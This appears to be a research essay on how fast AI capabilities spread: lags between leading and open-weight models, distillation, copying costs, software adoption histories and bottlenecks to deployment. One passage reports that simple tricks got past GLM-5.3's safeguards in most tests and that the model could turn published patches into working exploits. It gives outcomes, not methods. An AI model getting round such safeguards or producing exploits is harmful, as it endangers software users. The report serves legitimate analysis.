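| Furniture assembly, Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cybersecurity index, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
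| General index, Raschka | December 2026 | 3 months, or 2 at release |

Most open-weight developers are not among the leader's closest rivals. In October 2026, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 169 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. At a rate of progress of 14 points a year, that three-point gap put Google less than three months behind.

### Why the true lag may be longer

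Developers can train models on public benchmark questions and many similar ones, deliberately or not. They can do this much less with private benchmarks. Around the middle of 2026, open-weight models were roughly eight to ten months behind on a set of eight private benchmarks, compared with four to six months on nine public ones. Some of the difference may come from the testing. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside companies, whose versions sometimes work slightly worse than the originals.

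The indexes can also miss a gap that appears in everyday work. When Epoch AI gave six models realistic tasks from its own office, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined ones. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks they chose, but that their own firm still preferred Fable, partly because Anthropic had built better products around it.

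All these measurements also start from a model's release, although the capability may have existed for months by then. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and a competitor releases its equal in September. The measured lag is four months, but the competitor's release comes eight months after the first developer finished its model. Cloutier and colleagues note, for example, that OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. If the leading companies now keep their strongest models to themselves, their lead could grow without changing any public index.

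It isn't clear whether the lag is getting shorter. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and ask how long open-weight developers took to match the first important closed model of each. They needed about 17 months for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.5 months for the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months for Claude Opus 4.5, which began the era of agents. The time roughly halves with each era, but the trend has only three points and is affected by the choice of models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which did better than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, kept its lead for six months.

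AISI also finds that the lag is shrinking from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open-weight models from most of 2025. On both the private and the public benchmarks, however, the lag was shortest in January 2025 and has grown since. All of these measurements put the lag at less than a year, but none gives much basis for predicting whether the next lag will be three months or nine.

### How competitors find out

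Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how advances spread between AI developers as researchers read each other's papers, gossip, and change jobs. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so someone who knows how a method works can join a rival within weeks.

Competitors also gain from knowing that something is possible. After Roger Bannister ran a mile in under four minutes in May 1954, John Landy beat his time 46 days later, and people often say that Bannister had shown him it could be done. But Landy had been close for more than a year, so he might have done it anyway. In AI, knowing that something is possible helps a developer decide which of many uncertain projects to give computing power to. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system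 for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, although little about it was public.

A competitor can also train its model on the answers of a better one, which is often called distillation. This transfers some of the ability itself, whereas someone who takes apart a rival's aeroplane learns how to build one but still has to build it. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens of output from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 are enough to teach another model much of R1's ability. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's answers, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. According to Fast Company Middle East, someone sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts in an apparent attempt to find out how it reasons.

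Distillation works less well when the student is much smaller than the teacher. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and scored 79.8% on a hard mathematics competition for school students. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Distilled models may do well on familiar benchmarks but answer less accurately on other subjects. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power a competitor needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

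### Patents, craft and computing power

Patents slowed the copying of physical inventions less than one might expect. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner found that a patent typically raised the imitator's costs by 11%, though by more for medicines, and that competitors had copied about 60% of the successful patented products within four years. The Wrights' patent was a stronger obstacle, as they and their successors sued other American builders for years, until the industry agreed to share its patents in 1917. Patents have hardly mattered in AI so far. Google received an American patent on the transformer in 2019, but nearly every competitor has built on that design.

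Craft knowledge still matters because training a large model involves many small decisions about data and equipment that no paper fully describes, much as machinists know things that are not in their drawings. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* offers practice as the simplest explanation for how such a small model could match the leading American ones. Z.ai has existed since 2019, and its founders' university group released the first GLM model in 2021, so it has been developing this line of models longer than almost anyone. A newcomer with the same published papers would probably take longer.

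Copying an AI breakthrough takes computing power, much as copying a physical invention takes a factory and tools. Even a competitor that understood a new method on the day of its release would usually need to run many experiments and then spend perhaps three months on a training run, during which the leader could move ahead again. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which they would not have to do if copying were easy. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the two combined.

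Copying can still be much cheaper than inventing. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4×10^24 operations and guesses that OpenAI used 4×10^25 for o1, the first reasoning model. If so, R1 took a tenth of the computing power that o1 did. Mansfield's imitators, by comparison, spent 65% as much as the innovators. This comparison makes copying AI look too cheap, because Mansfield counted the whole cost of bringing a product to market, while Epoch's figures leave out experiments.

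### Discovery without copying

Sometimes a competitor arrives at the same result without copying it. In 1971 Stephen Cook, a computer scientist in Toronto, published a proof about satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values meets a list of conditions. He showed that a fast method for solving this problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

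Leonid Levin, working in the Soviet Union, independently made essentially the same discovery as Cook and published it in 1973. Someone who knew only the publication dates might conclude that Levin had needed two years to copy Cook. The lags between AI model releases can mislead in the same way, since release dates can't show whether a competitor copied an advance or was already close to it.

Cook and Levin both worked on a question that other researchers had already raised, about when a computer can avoid searching through every possibility. Inventors of physical devices have also reached the same idea at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the American patent office on the same day in 1876. If an invention lacks only one component and everybody has the others, several people are likely to be close to finding it. The missing-component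 argument is therefore a reason to expect short leads, even if nobody leaks anything.

In 1972 Richard Karp used the result in Cook's paper to show that 21 problems, many well known, were all equally hard in this sense. He could build on it so quickly because a published proof contains everything needed to reproduce the result. AI developers usually release new models without publishing their parameters or the full method behind them, so competitors have much more to work out.

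### Would rivals soon copy on-the-job learning?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel predicts that competitors would reproduce a breakthrough. He expects one developer to make some initial progress, and thinks anyone who played with the new feature would see how it worked. Other developers would then copy it and improve it slightly. Advantages that were supposed to reinforce themselves, such as having the most chatbot users, have so far done little to reduce competition. Patel isn't sure why, but he suggests staff poaching, rumours and reverse engineering as possible causes. A developer that suddenly produced a complete solution might win outright, but he expects the first version to be weak.

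Reasoning models are the best precedent, and they mostly support him. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, so the secrecy gained OpenAI little time. But R1 was still 12 points behind on the tests used by Cloutier and colleagues, and DeepSeek didn't close the gap until May 2025. A rival might likewise release its first version of on-the-job learning in four months and match the original in eight or nine.

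On-the-job learning could be harder to copy than reasoning for two reasons. First, distillation would help less. A reasoning model's answers contain steps that another model can learn from, but if an AI has become good at paying a firm's invoices, its output shows what it has learned about invoices and not how it learned. Second, a developer can test a reasoning model on thousands of mathematics problems overnight, but might have to wait months to see whether an AI keeps improving at a job. Simulated jobs would shorten the wait if they were realistic enough. The leader has to wait for its own tests too, but it will have finished them by the time its rivals start.

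The leader's customers might also be slow to leave. In the earlier example, an AI needed 18 weeks to learn its job in an accounts department. If a rival caught up after four months, the AIs at the leader's first customers would have almost finished learning. A firm that switched would have to start the 18 weeks again, unless it could transfer what the old AI had learned. Competitors can copy a method much more easily than months of experience inside another firm. On-the-job learning could therefore be a stronger advantage than the ones Patel dismisses, because a chatbot's users lose very little when they try another chatbot.

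Patel is therefore probably right that the largest developers would have the method within a year, perhaps within a few months. He has less reason to assume that the first developer would lose its customers as quickly.

### Prices and the value of a lead

Copying reduces prices well before a capability becomes ordinary. AISI compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair could solve every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. In another pair, the older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and a customer who ran an open-weight model on its own chips might pay more or less.

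Leading developers can keep earning money by moving on to harder tasks. Interconnects argues that customers save a great deal once an open-weight model can do a task, but that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Many firms would switch to a much cheaper model if it did their work equally well, so Interconnects thinks OpenAI and Anthropic need to stay meaningfully ahead to maintain their growth. A developer that introduced on-the-job learning might have only a few months to set its own price, and would have to spend some of the revenue on its next advance.

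When several companies offer a capability, one company's caution or high prices can't hold up every customer. A hospital or bank that isn't allowed to send its records to an outside company can run an open-weight version itself. But copying the method doesn't produce more chips to run it on, so customers could still have to wait even with ten suppliers.

A four-month lead matters little if firms need ten years to reorganise around a capability, because competitors catch up with 97% of that time remaining. It matters much more where a few months can decide the outcome, most clearly in computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities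 in critical software before similar models became widely available.

That head start lasted about five months. The Anthropic researchers describe GLM-5.3 as having similarly strong abilities, although it scores 5 points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. In their tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards at least 64% of the time. Epoch also reports that the model could turn published Firefox repairs into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. The five months made defenders safer only if they repaired the flaws they found.

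A short lead could also grow if the leader used its new capability to do research. An AI that learned on the job might help most in the laboratory that built it, where it could start months before any competitor's version. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gains from using AI in research were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. If it does, a four-month lead would let the leader start work on the next model with better help than its competitors have.

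## Is the history of software a better guide than the history of physical inventions?

The history of software is a better guide than the history of machines to how soon people can start using a new AI capability, but only slightly better at predicting how long they will take to change their work around it. One browser update reached 97% of its users in three weeks, while a new system of internet addresses took 28 years to reach half of Google's users, even though copying cost almost nothing in both cases.

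### How a reference class sets the forecast

Forecasters take base rates from a set of past cases, called a reference class, and the choice of class can largely determine the forecast. In Epoch AI's data on household technologies, the time to reach 70% of American homes fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000, a trend that implies about 13 years for ChatGPT. A forecaster who used browser updates instead would have predicted a few weeks, or more than 28 years using internet addresses.

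How long ChatGPT's adoption took also depends on the starting date. It took two years longer if we count from GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and decades if we count from the first language models. Epoch AI thinks the earliest date is unreasonable, though, because those models were much less useful.

The history of software is a useful guide to AI if the same causes speed up or delay the spread of both, not simply because AI is software. Like other software, AI can be copied cheaply, delivered over the internet and used on devices that people already own. It differs in how much computing power each user needs, and in doing work that people would otherwise do themselves.

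Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI with electricity, note in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that people's habits change slowly but fairly predictably, while changes that many parties must make together are much less predictable. Software has had to overcome both obstacles, so its history can help show when each one matters. The useful questions about each case are what the adopter had to change, whether the benefit depended on other people adopting, and who bore the consequences of errors.

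### Music, browsers and video meetings

Napster, a program launched in June 1999, let people copy music files from each other's computers. According to Computerworld, the number of people using it at home in the United States rose from 1.1 million in February 2000 to 6.7 million in August, or 8.5% of home internet users. The Pew Research Center found that by early 2001, 51% of internet users aged 18 to 29 had downloaded music.

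A Napster user needed only a computer and an internet connection, and someone who got a faulty file lost a few minutes and had to download another. The larger burdens fell on record companies, which lost control of their music, and on universities, which had to carry the traffic. TechSpot reports that American universities began to block Napster in early 2000 because it accounted for about half of their external internet traffic. The program was useless without other users because the music came from their computers, but each new user added songs for everyone else.

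Browser updates come close to a controlled experiment because several companies gave away similar browsers that differed in how much users had to do to update them. In *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*, Duebendorfer and Frei (2009) used records from Google's servers to measure how many people had the newest version of each browser 21 days after its release.

| Browser | What the user had to do | Share on the newest version after 21 days |
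|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Nothing, except restart the browser at some point | 97% |
| Firefox | Click once and restart | 85% |
| Safari | Install the update through the operating system | 53% |
| Opera | Install the browser again, with about ten decisions | 24% |

Chrome had been available only since September 2008, so its early users were probably keener on new software than most people, and Duebendorfer worked for Google. But Safari's share fell to 33% or less when Apple began to require a recent version of its operating system, which suggests that the demands on users made a real difference. Duebendorfer and Frei studied only small updates, which hardly change how anyone uses a browser, and left out major new versions because those are much harder to adopt.

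If an update broke a website, most people could open it in another browser. Companies had more to lose, because an update might break software they had built for themselves. Chromium's *Chrome Security Update FAQ* says companies can temporarily keep Chrome's old behaviour while they fix such problems.

Video meetings are the third fast case. Zoom launched its service in 2013 and had 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019. By April 2020, after the pandemic had closed offices, it had more than 300 million, according to Engadget's *Zoom usage peaked at 300 million daily participants in April* (2020). That figure counts a person once for each meeting they join, so the number of people was smaller. A video meeting is useful only if the others join, but in March 2020 almost everyone had the same reason to do so. Employees had to change where they worked, but their meetings often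 had the same people and agenda, and a failed call usually wasted only a few minutes.

### Health records, internet addresses, old code and patches

Hospitals had experimented with computerised records since the 1960s, but only 9% of American hospitals had adopted an electronic health record system by 2008. *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records* (2026) puts the share at 44% in 2012, 76% in 2014 and 98% in 2018. It also reports that adoption among doctors in office practices rose from 17% in 2008 to 91% in 2024.

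A hospital that bought such a system had to change how its staff recorded examinations, ordered tests and prescribed drugs while still treating patients. A mistake could injure someone and cost the hospital money. Some of the benefit also depended on other hospitals and clinics. HealthLeaders reports that one of the main barriers to exchanging records was that the intended recipient had no system to receive them.

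The internet's new addressing system has spread even more slowly. Every device on the internet needs an address, and the old system, IPv4, has only about 4.3 billion. Engineers designed its replacement, IPv6, in 1998 (Tom's Hardware). In September 2015, just over 8% of Google's users connected through IPv6 (York, 2015, *Google Stats Now Showing Over 8% IPv6*). The share first passed half on 28 March 2026, when it reached 50.10% (Ford, 2026, *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*).

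Ordinary users didn't have to do anything, but network operators had to spend a lot of money and effort. IPv4 and IPv6 can't communicate directly, so a company that adopted IPv6 early still needed IPv4 to reach most of the internet. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) adds that many operators had already invested heavily in IPv4 and wanted a return on it. They could postpone the change by letting many devices share one address. Newer companies such as India's Reliance Jio had no old network and often found it cheaper to start with IPv6.

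The global figure covers large differences between countries. Ford reports 73% for France and 10% for neighbouring Spain. The global figure also depends on the method. APNIC, the organisation that distributes internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, weights countries by their number of internet users and gets 42%.

COBOL, a programming language from 1959, still runs important systems in banks and governments. *Information Technology* (2025), a review by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), identified the 11 federal systems most in need of replacement. They were 23 to 60 years old, and eight used outdated languages. The two at the Treasury, aged 51 and 59, ran on COBOL and assembly code. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernising three of the ten systems that GAO had singled out in 2019.

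These agencies could have replaced their systems without waiting for anyone else to do the same, but they risked something going wrong during the change. In *The Race to Fix Aging Computer Systems Heats Up With AI's Help* (Insurance Journal, 2025), Görkem Köseoğlu, a former chief technology officer of the Dutch bank ING, said that often only a few people know the old code, and that a bank, which is accountable if payments stop, has to keep operating while it moves to the new code.

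Organisations often leave security patches, which repair flaws in existing software, uninstalled, even though they are usually free and seldom change how anyone works. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that organisations fully repaired only 26% of the critical flaws on an official list of those that attackers were already using, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43, though that median presumably leaves out flaws that nobody finished repairing. The study covered more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, and the median number of such flaws each had to repair rose from 11 to 16.

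Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, gives a median repair time of only nine days. He counts every affected machine separately, so a firm could repair most of its computers in nine days and still need six weeks for the last few. After 28 days, 35% of the cases he counted were still open. Abbasi blames a growing workload and the time people spend assessing flaws, getting approval and waiting for a scheduled time to interrupt a system. His employer, Qualys, sells security software, so it benefits if customers conclude that people are too slow.

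### The three questions compared

| Case | Speed | What did the adopter have to change? | Did the benefit depend on others? | Who paid for errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napster, from 1999 | 8.5% of US home internet users in 14 months | Almost nothing | Yes, but each new user added music | Users, a little; record companies and universities bore the larger costs |
| Chrome updates, from 2008 | 97% of users in three weeks | Nothing | No | Users, usually a little |
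| Zoom, from 2013 | 10 million to 300 million daily participants in four months | Where people met, but not much about the meeting | Yes, and others switched at the same time | Users, usually a little |
| Electronic health records, from the 1960s | 9% of US hospitals in 2008, 98% in 2018 | Most clinical routines | Partly | Hospitals, doctors and patients |
| IPv6, from 1998 | 8% of Google's users in 2015, 50% in 2026 | The operator's network | Yes, heavily | Network operators and their customers |
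| Replacing old federal systems, from 2019 | 3 of 10 in under six years | Central systems that had to keep running | Hardly | The agency and the public |
| Patches for flaws under attack, 2025 | 26% fully repaired; median 43 days | Usually little, after testing | Hardly | The organisation that installed them |

The seven cases roughly fit the idea that easy copying speeds adoption only when adopters have to change little. But they test it weakly, because all seven are well known for being fast or slow, and it is easy to call a change small after learning that people made it quickly. The browsers are better evidence because the number of steps each required was clear before anyone measured adoption, and adoption was lower for each browser that required more steps.

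Expensive errors can slow the adoption of software even when the work stays the same. A company patch and a Chrome update do much the same thing, but a bad patch may stop a company's own factory or website, so companies test patches first. A delay of 43 days is long compared with Chrome's, but it's about a 240th of the time that IPv6 took to reach half of Google's users.

Whether software needs other users to be useful is a poor predictor of how quickly it spreads. Napster and Zoom both needed other users and spread quickly, whereas a government agency can replace its COBOL system alone and may still take decades. How much early adopters gain seems to matter more. Someone who joined Napster early could copy music from whoever else was online, but a network operator that adopted IPv6 in 2000 could reach hardly anyone with it.

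Students' use of AI fits the pattern well. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, surveyed students at Middlebury College in Vermont between December 2024 and February 2025. They found that 82.5% used generative AI for their studies, up from fewer than 10% before spring 2023. They attribute the speed to free access on devices students already had, and to benefits that required no special training or reorganisation. Just over a quarter of students responded, but a separate student survey found a similar figure of 85.2%.

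Even free access doesn't guarantee use, since only 10% of the Middlebury students knew that their college offered premium AI tools.

### When a subsidy or a crisis overcame the delay

Health records are the clearest counterexample, because hospitals had to change a great deal and still moved fast once the government paid them. In 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act, which offered payments to hospitals and doctors who used electronic records. The researchers Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared 4,268 hospitals that could receive the money with 851 that could not. Fierce Healthcare gives their results for the years before and after the payments:

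| Hospitals | Yearly rise in adoption before | Yearly rise afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible for payments | 3.2 points | 14.2 points |
| Not eligible | 0.1 points | 3.3 points |

Adoption sped up by 11 points a year at eligible hospitals and by 3.2 at the others, so the payments may have added about 7.8 points a year. The comparison is imperfect because many ineligible hospitals were psychiatric or rehabilitation hospitals, with different needs and less money. But the effect is large. At 3.2 points a year, American hospitals would have needed about 25 years to get from 9% to 90%, and they took between eight and ten.

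Fast adoption was expensive. According to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*, hospitals received $21 billion, which comes to about $5 million for each eligible hospital in the study. The payments also led to adoption sooner than to better medicine. When the results came out, Jha wrote that the hard part would now be using the records to improve care.

A crisis can speed up adoption more than a subsidy can. Cloud Wars reports that one large bank, which had never been a Zoom customer, deployed about 175,000 licences in a single quarter of 2020. Banks usually take much longer to approve new software, but this one needed a way to hold meetings right away.

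An urgent response was less effective against the flaw in Log4j, a free component that programmers had built into thousands of other programs. In December 2021 researchers revealed that the flaw let attackers take control of computers. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, issued an emergency order, *ED 22-02*, telling federal agencies to patch vulnerable devices connected to the internet immediately. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) reported that one government department spent 33,000 hours on the problem, or about 16 years of full-time work for one person. But the board still expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

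The bank knew what it needed and could install it on ordinary laptops. With Log4j, organisations first had to find every program that contained the component, then decide whether repairing it might break something important. A crisis gives people a strong reason to act, but the work may still be extensive.

### Problems with software as a reference class

Well-known software is mostly software that succeeded. Suppose ten out of 100 new programs reach most of their intended users within five years and the other 90 never do. Someone who studied only the ten would expect a new program to succeed within five years, although it would have a 90% chance of failing. Epoch AI's household trend has this problem because it includes only technologies that reached 70% of homes. That rule excluded even the internet, which had not reached 70% when the data ended in 2005. Epoch AI acknowledges the bias but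 thinks it has little effect on its conclusion.

A capability that had really been missing would be less likely to fail than an ordinary new program. Its first version could still disappoint people, and a forecast based on Napster and Zoom would miss that possibility. Case lists can also be biased towards failure. GAO was looking for the worst federal systems, so its findings are weak evidence of how long an average office takes to replace its software.

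Another weakness of the software evidence is that user counts often include people who tried something once. The Register (2000) reported that Napster claimed about 32 million users in total, while the research firm Media Metrix counted 6.7 million Americans who used it at home in August 2000 and 1.2 million who used it at work. Users in other countries explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

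Napster's own figures then fell almost as fast as they had risen. ClickZ's *Napster Users Fan Out in Search of File-Swapping Apps* reports a drop from a peak of 26.4 million users in February 2001 to 18.3 million in June. Total time on Napster fell from 6.3 billion minutes a month to 2.2 billion, so the average user went from about four hours a month to two. The decline was partly because a court had ordered Napster to stop the free exchange of music. Many people moved to other services. By August, rivals such as Morpheus and Grokster had 6.9 million users and Napster had 5.5 million, according to Stereophile's *No Slowdown in File Sharing*. Napster's total therefore overstated how many people were using the program in 2000, and by 2001 it left out many who were still sharing music.

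Counts of AI users have the same problem. Only 10.6% of Middlebury students used AI daily or almost daily. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was 11% in 2023 and 12% in 2024. Transcription changes little about a doctor's work, so the gap between overall use and use for second opinions also fits the pattern in the software cases.

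A more basic objection is that ordinary software doesn't do the adopter's work. A health record system stores what a nurse enters, and Zoom carries what people say. An AI that learned on the job would do that work, which could make adoption faster or slower than the software cases suggest. An employer who could save most of a salary would accept more disruption than one who only wanted better records. But staff might be reluctant to help introduce it, and an AI that makes decisions can make more expensive mistakes than a program that only records decisions. Outsourcing might be a closer comparison for some firms because it also involves handing over a whole job, although a contractor normally accepts some liability for the work.

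The history of software also fits physical work poorly. A developer could send a new skill to every warehouse robot overnight, but a warehouse with ten robots and work for 200 would have to wait for a factory to build the other 190. An AI in a biology laboratory might plan a hundred experiments in a minute and then wait a week for cells to grow. For this kind of work, the history of the electric motor is still a useful guide to the delay, even if the history of software is a better guide to how quickly the skill would spread.

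### Where on-the-job learning would fall

If AI could learn on the job, how much people had to change and how much they could lose from its errors would depend on how they used it. If ChatGPT began to remember corrections, its users would have to change almost nothing, and most errors would do them little harm. If the AI took over a clerk's job, the firm would have to arrange access, instruction and supervision, and would normally bear the losses from its mistakes. Both the changes and the possible losses would be much greater in an old payment system or a hospital.

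The answer to the second question is more encouraging, because one firm could benefit from an AI that learned its accounts even if no other firm had one. It would not have to wait for its suppliers and customers to adopt one too, as the first IPv6 operators had to wait for others. Wider adoption might still help, since copies that shared their experience might learn faster.

The cases give a rough range for how long it would take half of the people or firms that could use the capability to start using it after it first becomes available.

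| Use | Closest cases | Rough adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| A feature of an assistant that people already use | Chrome updates; students' use of AI | 3 weeks to 2 years |
| Taking over jobs in ordinary offices | Health records, with and without the subsidy | 4 to 16 years |
| Work that depends on old central systems, or where errors are very expensive | Health records without the subsidy; IPv6 | 16 to 28 years |

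American hospitals passed the halfway mark about four years after the 2009 law. At their earlier pace of 3.2 points a year, they would have needed 16 years to get from zero to half. IPv6 took 28 years to get that far. Using hospitals as a guide to ordinary offices is a guess. Most offices have less at stake than a hospital, which should make them faster, but they haven't been offered $5 million each, as hospitals were.

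These estimates also assume that the capability works well from the start and that developers have enough chips to serve everyone. A crisis could shorten any of them, and strict licensing could lengthen the last. One company could fall into all three rows. Its staff might start using a learning assistant within a month of its release, while its accounts department waits five years to hand a job over to it and the company keeps it out of the COBOL payment system for twenty.

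## Can AI remove the obstacles to its own adoption?

AI may be able to do much of the work needed for its own adoption, which no physical invention could. An electric motor could drive machinery but could not work out a better factory layout, so owners had to wait for engineers to do it. An AI could write the software that connects it to a firm's records, teach staff to use it, check results and draft an application to a regulator. This would speed up the reorganisation of work, which is the stage of adoption that easy copying shortens least. But an AI cannot consent on other people's behalf, shorten a financial quarter, or find out how patients respond to a treatment before some have received it.

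### Which obstacles yield to more thinking?

Connecting an AI to existing software is mostly programming, which AI already does well, so this obstacle should shrink the most. Even so, AI developers have sent engineers to do it. AI as Normal Technology describes how OpenAI's "forward deployed engineers" help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and work directly with farmers, on features such as personalised pesticide advice. An AI might one day do this work in an afternoon, but farmers would still have to wait until harvest to see whether the advice was good.

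AI can speed up training too, though by less. It can write a separate course for each employee and answer questions at any hour, but employees still need time to practise and a reason to learn. The AI also depends on them to explain what nobody in the firm has written down.

One AI can check another's work in seconds. But a firm also needs a record of success before it stops checking, and that record grows only as fast as real cases come in.

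Regulatory filings can run to thousands of pages, and an AI could draft most of them. In the earlier example of a diagnostic system, trials took two years, federal review took one, and payment and hospital contracts took three. If AI halved the time for everything except the trials, the total would fall from six years to four. Halving that time again would save one more year, but faster drafting could not bring the total below the two years needed for trials.

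Consent is harder to speed up. Staff, customers and insurers can refuse, sometimes for good reasons, and an AI can do little about that except help the firm offer better terms or arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, an AI will have about as much trouble as a manager would in winning over a clerk who expects to lose her job.

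Physical obstacles also remain. An AI can design a warehouse or a data centre, but builders still have to pour the concrete.

Even where AI can't speed up a test, it may be able to shorten the wait by reducing how much testing is needed. A firm that tests an AI on last year's accounts may need a shorter trial this year, and a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them.

### Removing one obstacle exposes the next

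Suppose a firm wants an AI to take over jobs in its accounts department. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that each step starts when the previous one ends.

| Step | People do all the work | AI does the mental work |
|---|---|---|
| Connect the AI to the firm's software | 16 weeks | 1 week |
| Get security and legal approval | 8 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Write procedures and train staff | 8 weeks | 3 weeks |
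| Get the bank and the auditor to agree | 6 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Run a trial through the end of a quarter | 13 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Total | 51 weeks | 28 weeks |

The AI cuts the total time by almost half. Connecting the software used to be the longest step, but now the trial is, and it takes up nearly half of the remaining time. Making the AI write software another ten times faster would save less than one more week.

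Computer engineers call this effect Amdahl's law. If a share s of a process becomes k times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k) times as fast. When s is a half, a tenfold improvement in that share makes the whole process 1.8 times as fast, and a hundredfold improvement makes it 1.98 times as fast. The whole process can't become more than twice as fast unless somebody also shortens the other half.

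There are already signs in science that when AI speeds up some tasks, others become the bottleneck. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

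A laboratory that has 12 ideas a year and can test 10 adds two to its backlog each year. If AI triples the number of ideas to 36, the backlog grows by 26 a year, and the laboratory makes more discoveries only if it gets better at choosing which 10 to test. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that AI might help by scoring hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and expected value. The survey did not measure how good the untested hypotheses were, so some of the backlog may not be worth testing. About half of the scientists also said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects.

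Checking uses up part of the time that AI saves. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that, among scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking is left with a little over five. Checking is much harder in biology than in mathematics. A biologist checking a prediction about a protein has to make the protein and test it, the same experiment that was already holding up the research.

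Robots could do some of those experiments. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to certain kinds of chemistry, and that experiments on animals are much harder to automate. The laboratories can also be extremely expensive.

The survey may overrepresent frequent AI users because it recruited scientists through online panels, and its figures for time saved are the scientists' own estimates. But data on actual use suggest a similar pattern. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's research messages. AI could make both much faster without shortening a six-month experiment.

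### Are the remaining limits outside AI's control?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI's power are external to it, so AI cannot overcome them by improving its own design. Even with a more capable model, a hospital still needs permission to use it, and two companies still have to agree to share their data. They apply the same argument to recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs a better successor. They doubt that this process would lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems would remain.

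Narayanan and Kapoor also think that many of these limits should be external. AI has its effects when people deploy it, so delays in deployment give governments, firms and individuals a chance to influence those effects. A hospital's approval committee is an obstacle to the developer, but it may also protect patients from a dangerous treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore worry about an AI that could remove every such obstacle.

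The argument is convincing about AI improving itself, but weaker when AI is used to reduce the obstacle. A regulator's approval queue is external to the AI under review, but it could still get shorter if the regulator's staff used AI to read applications. Two companies might agree to share data sooner if an AI drafted the contract and built a system that kept each company's secrets from the other. External obstacles are therefore not always fixed, and each one needs its own estimate of how much mental work it involves.

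*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to deploy the machines. The 69-year difference could be read as evidence of long delays in adoption.

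However, the forecasts are too unstable to support firm conclusions. The estimated date for full automation moved 48 years earlier between two surveys a year apart, and Sarma and colleagues note that the wording of a question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. A machine that outperformed people at every task would also be better at installing machines, and it isn't clear that the researchers took this into account.

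### Do past adoption lags still apply?

People who expect faster spread can reply that every past adoption lag involved a technology that did not help with its own introduction. Motors did not draw factory plans, and health record systems did not train nurses. The lags therefore measure how fast people reorganised their work without much help from the technology, and may be weak evidence about how fast an AI that can do part of the reorganising would spread.

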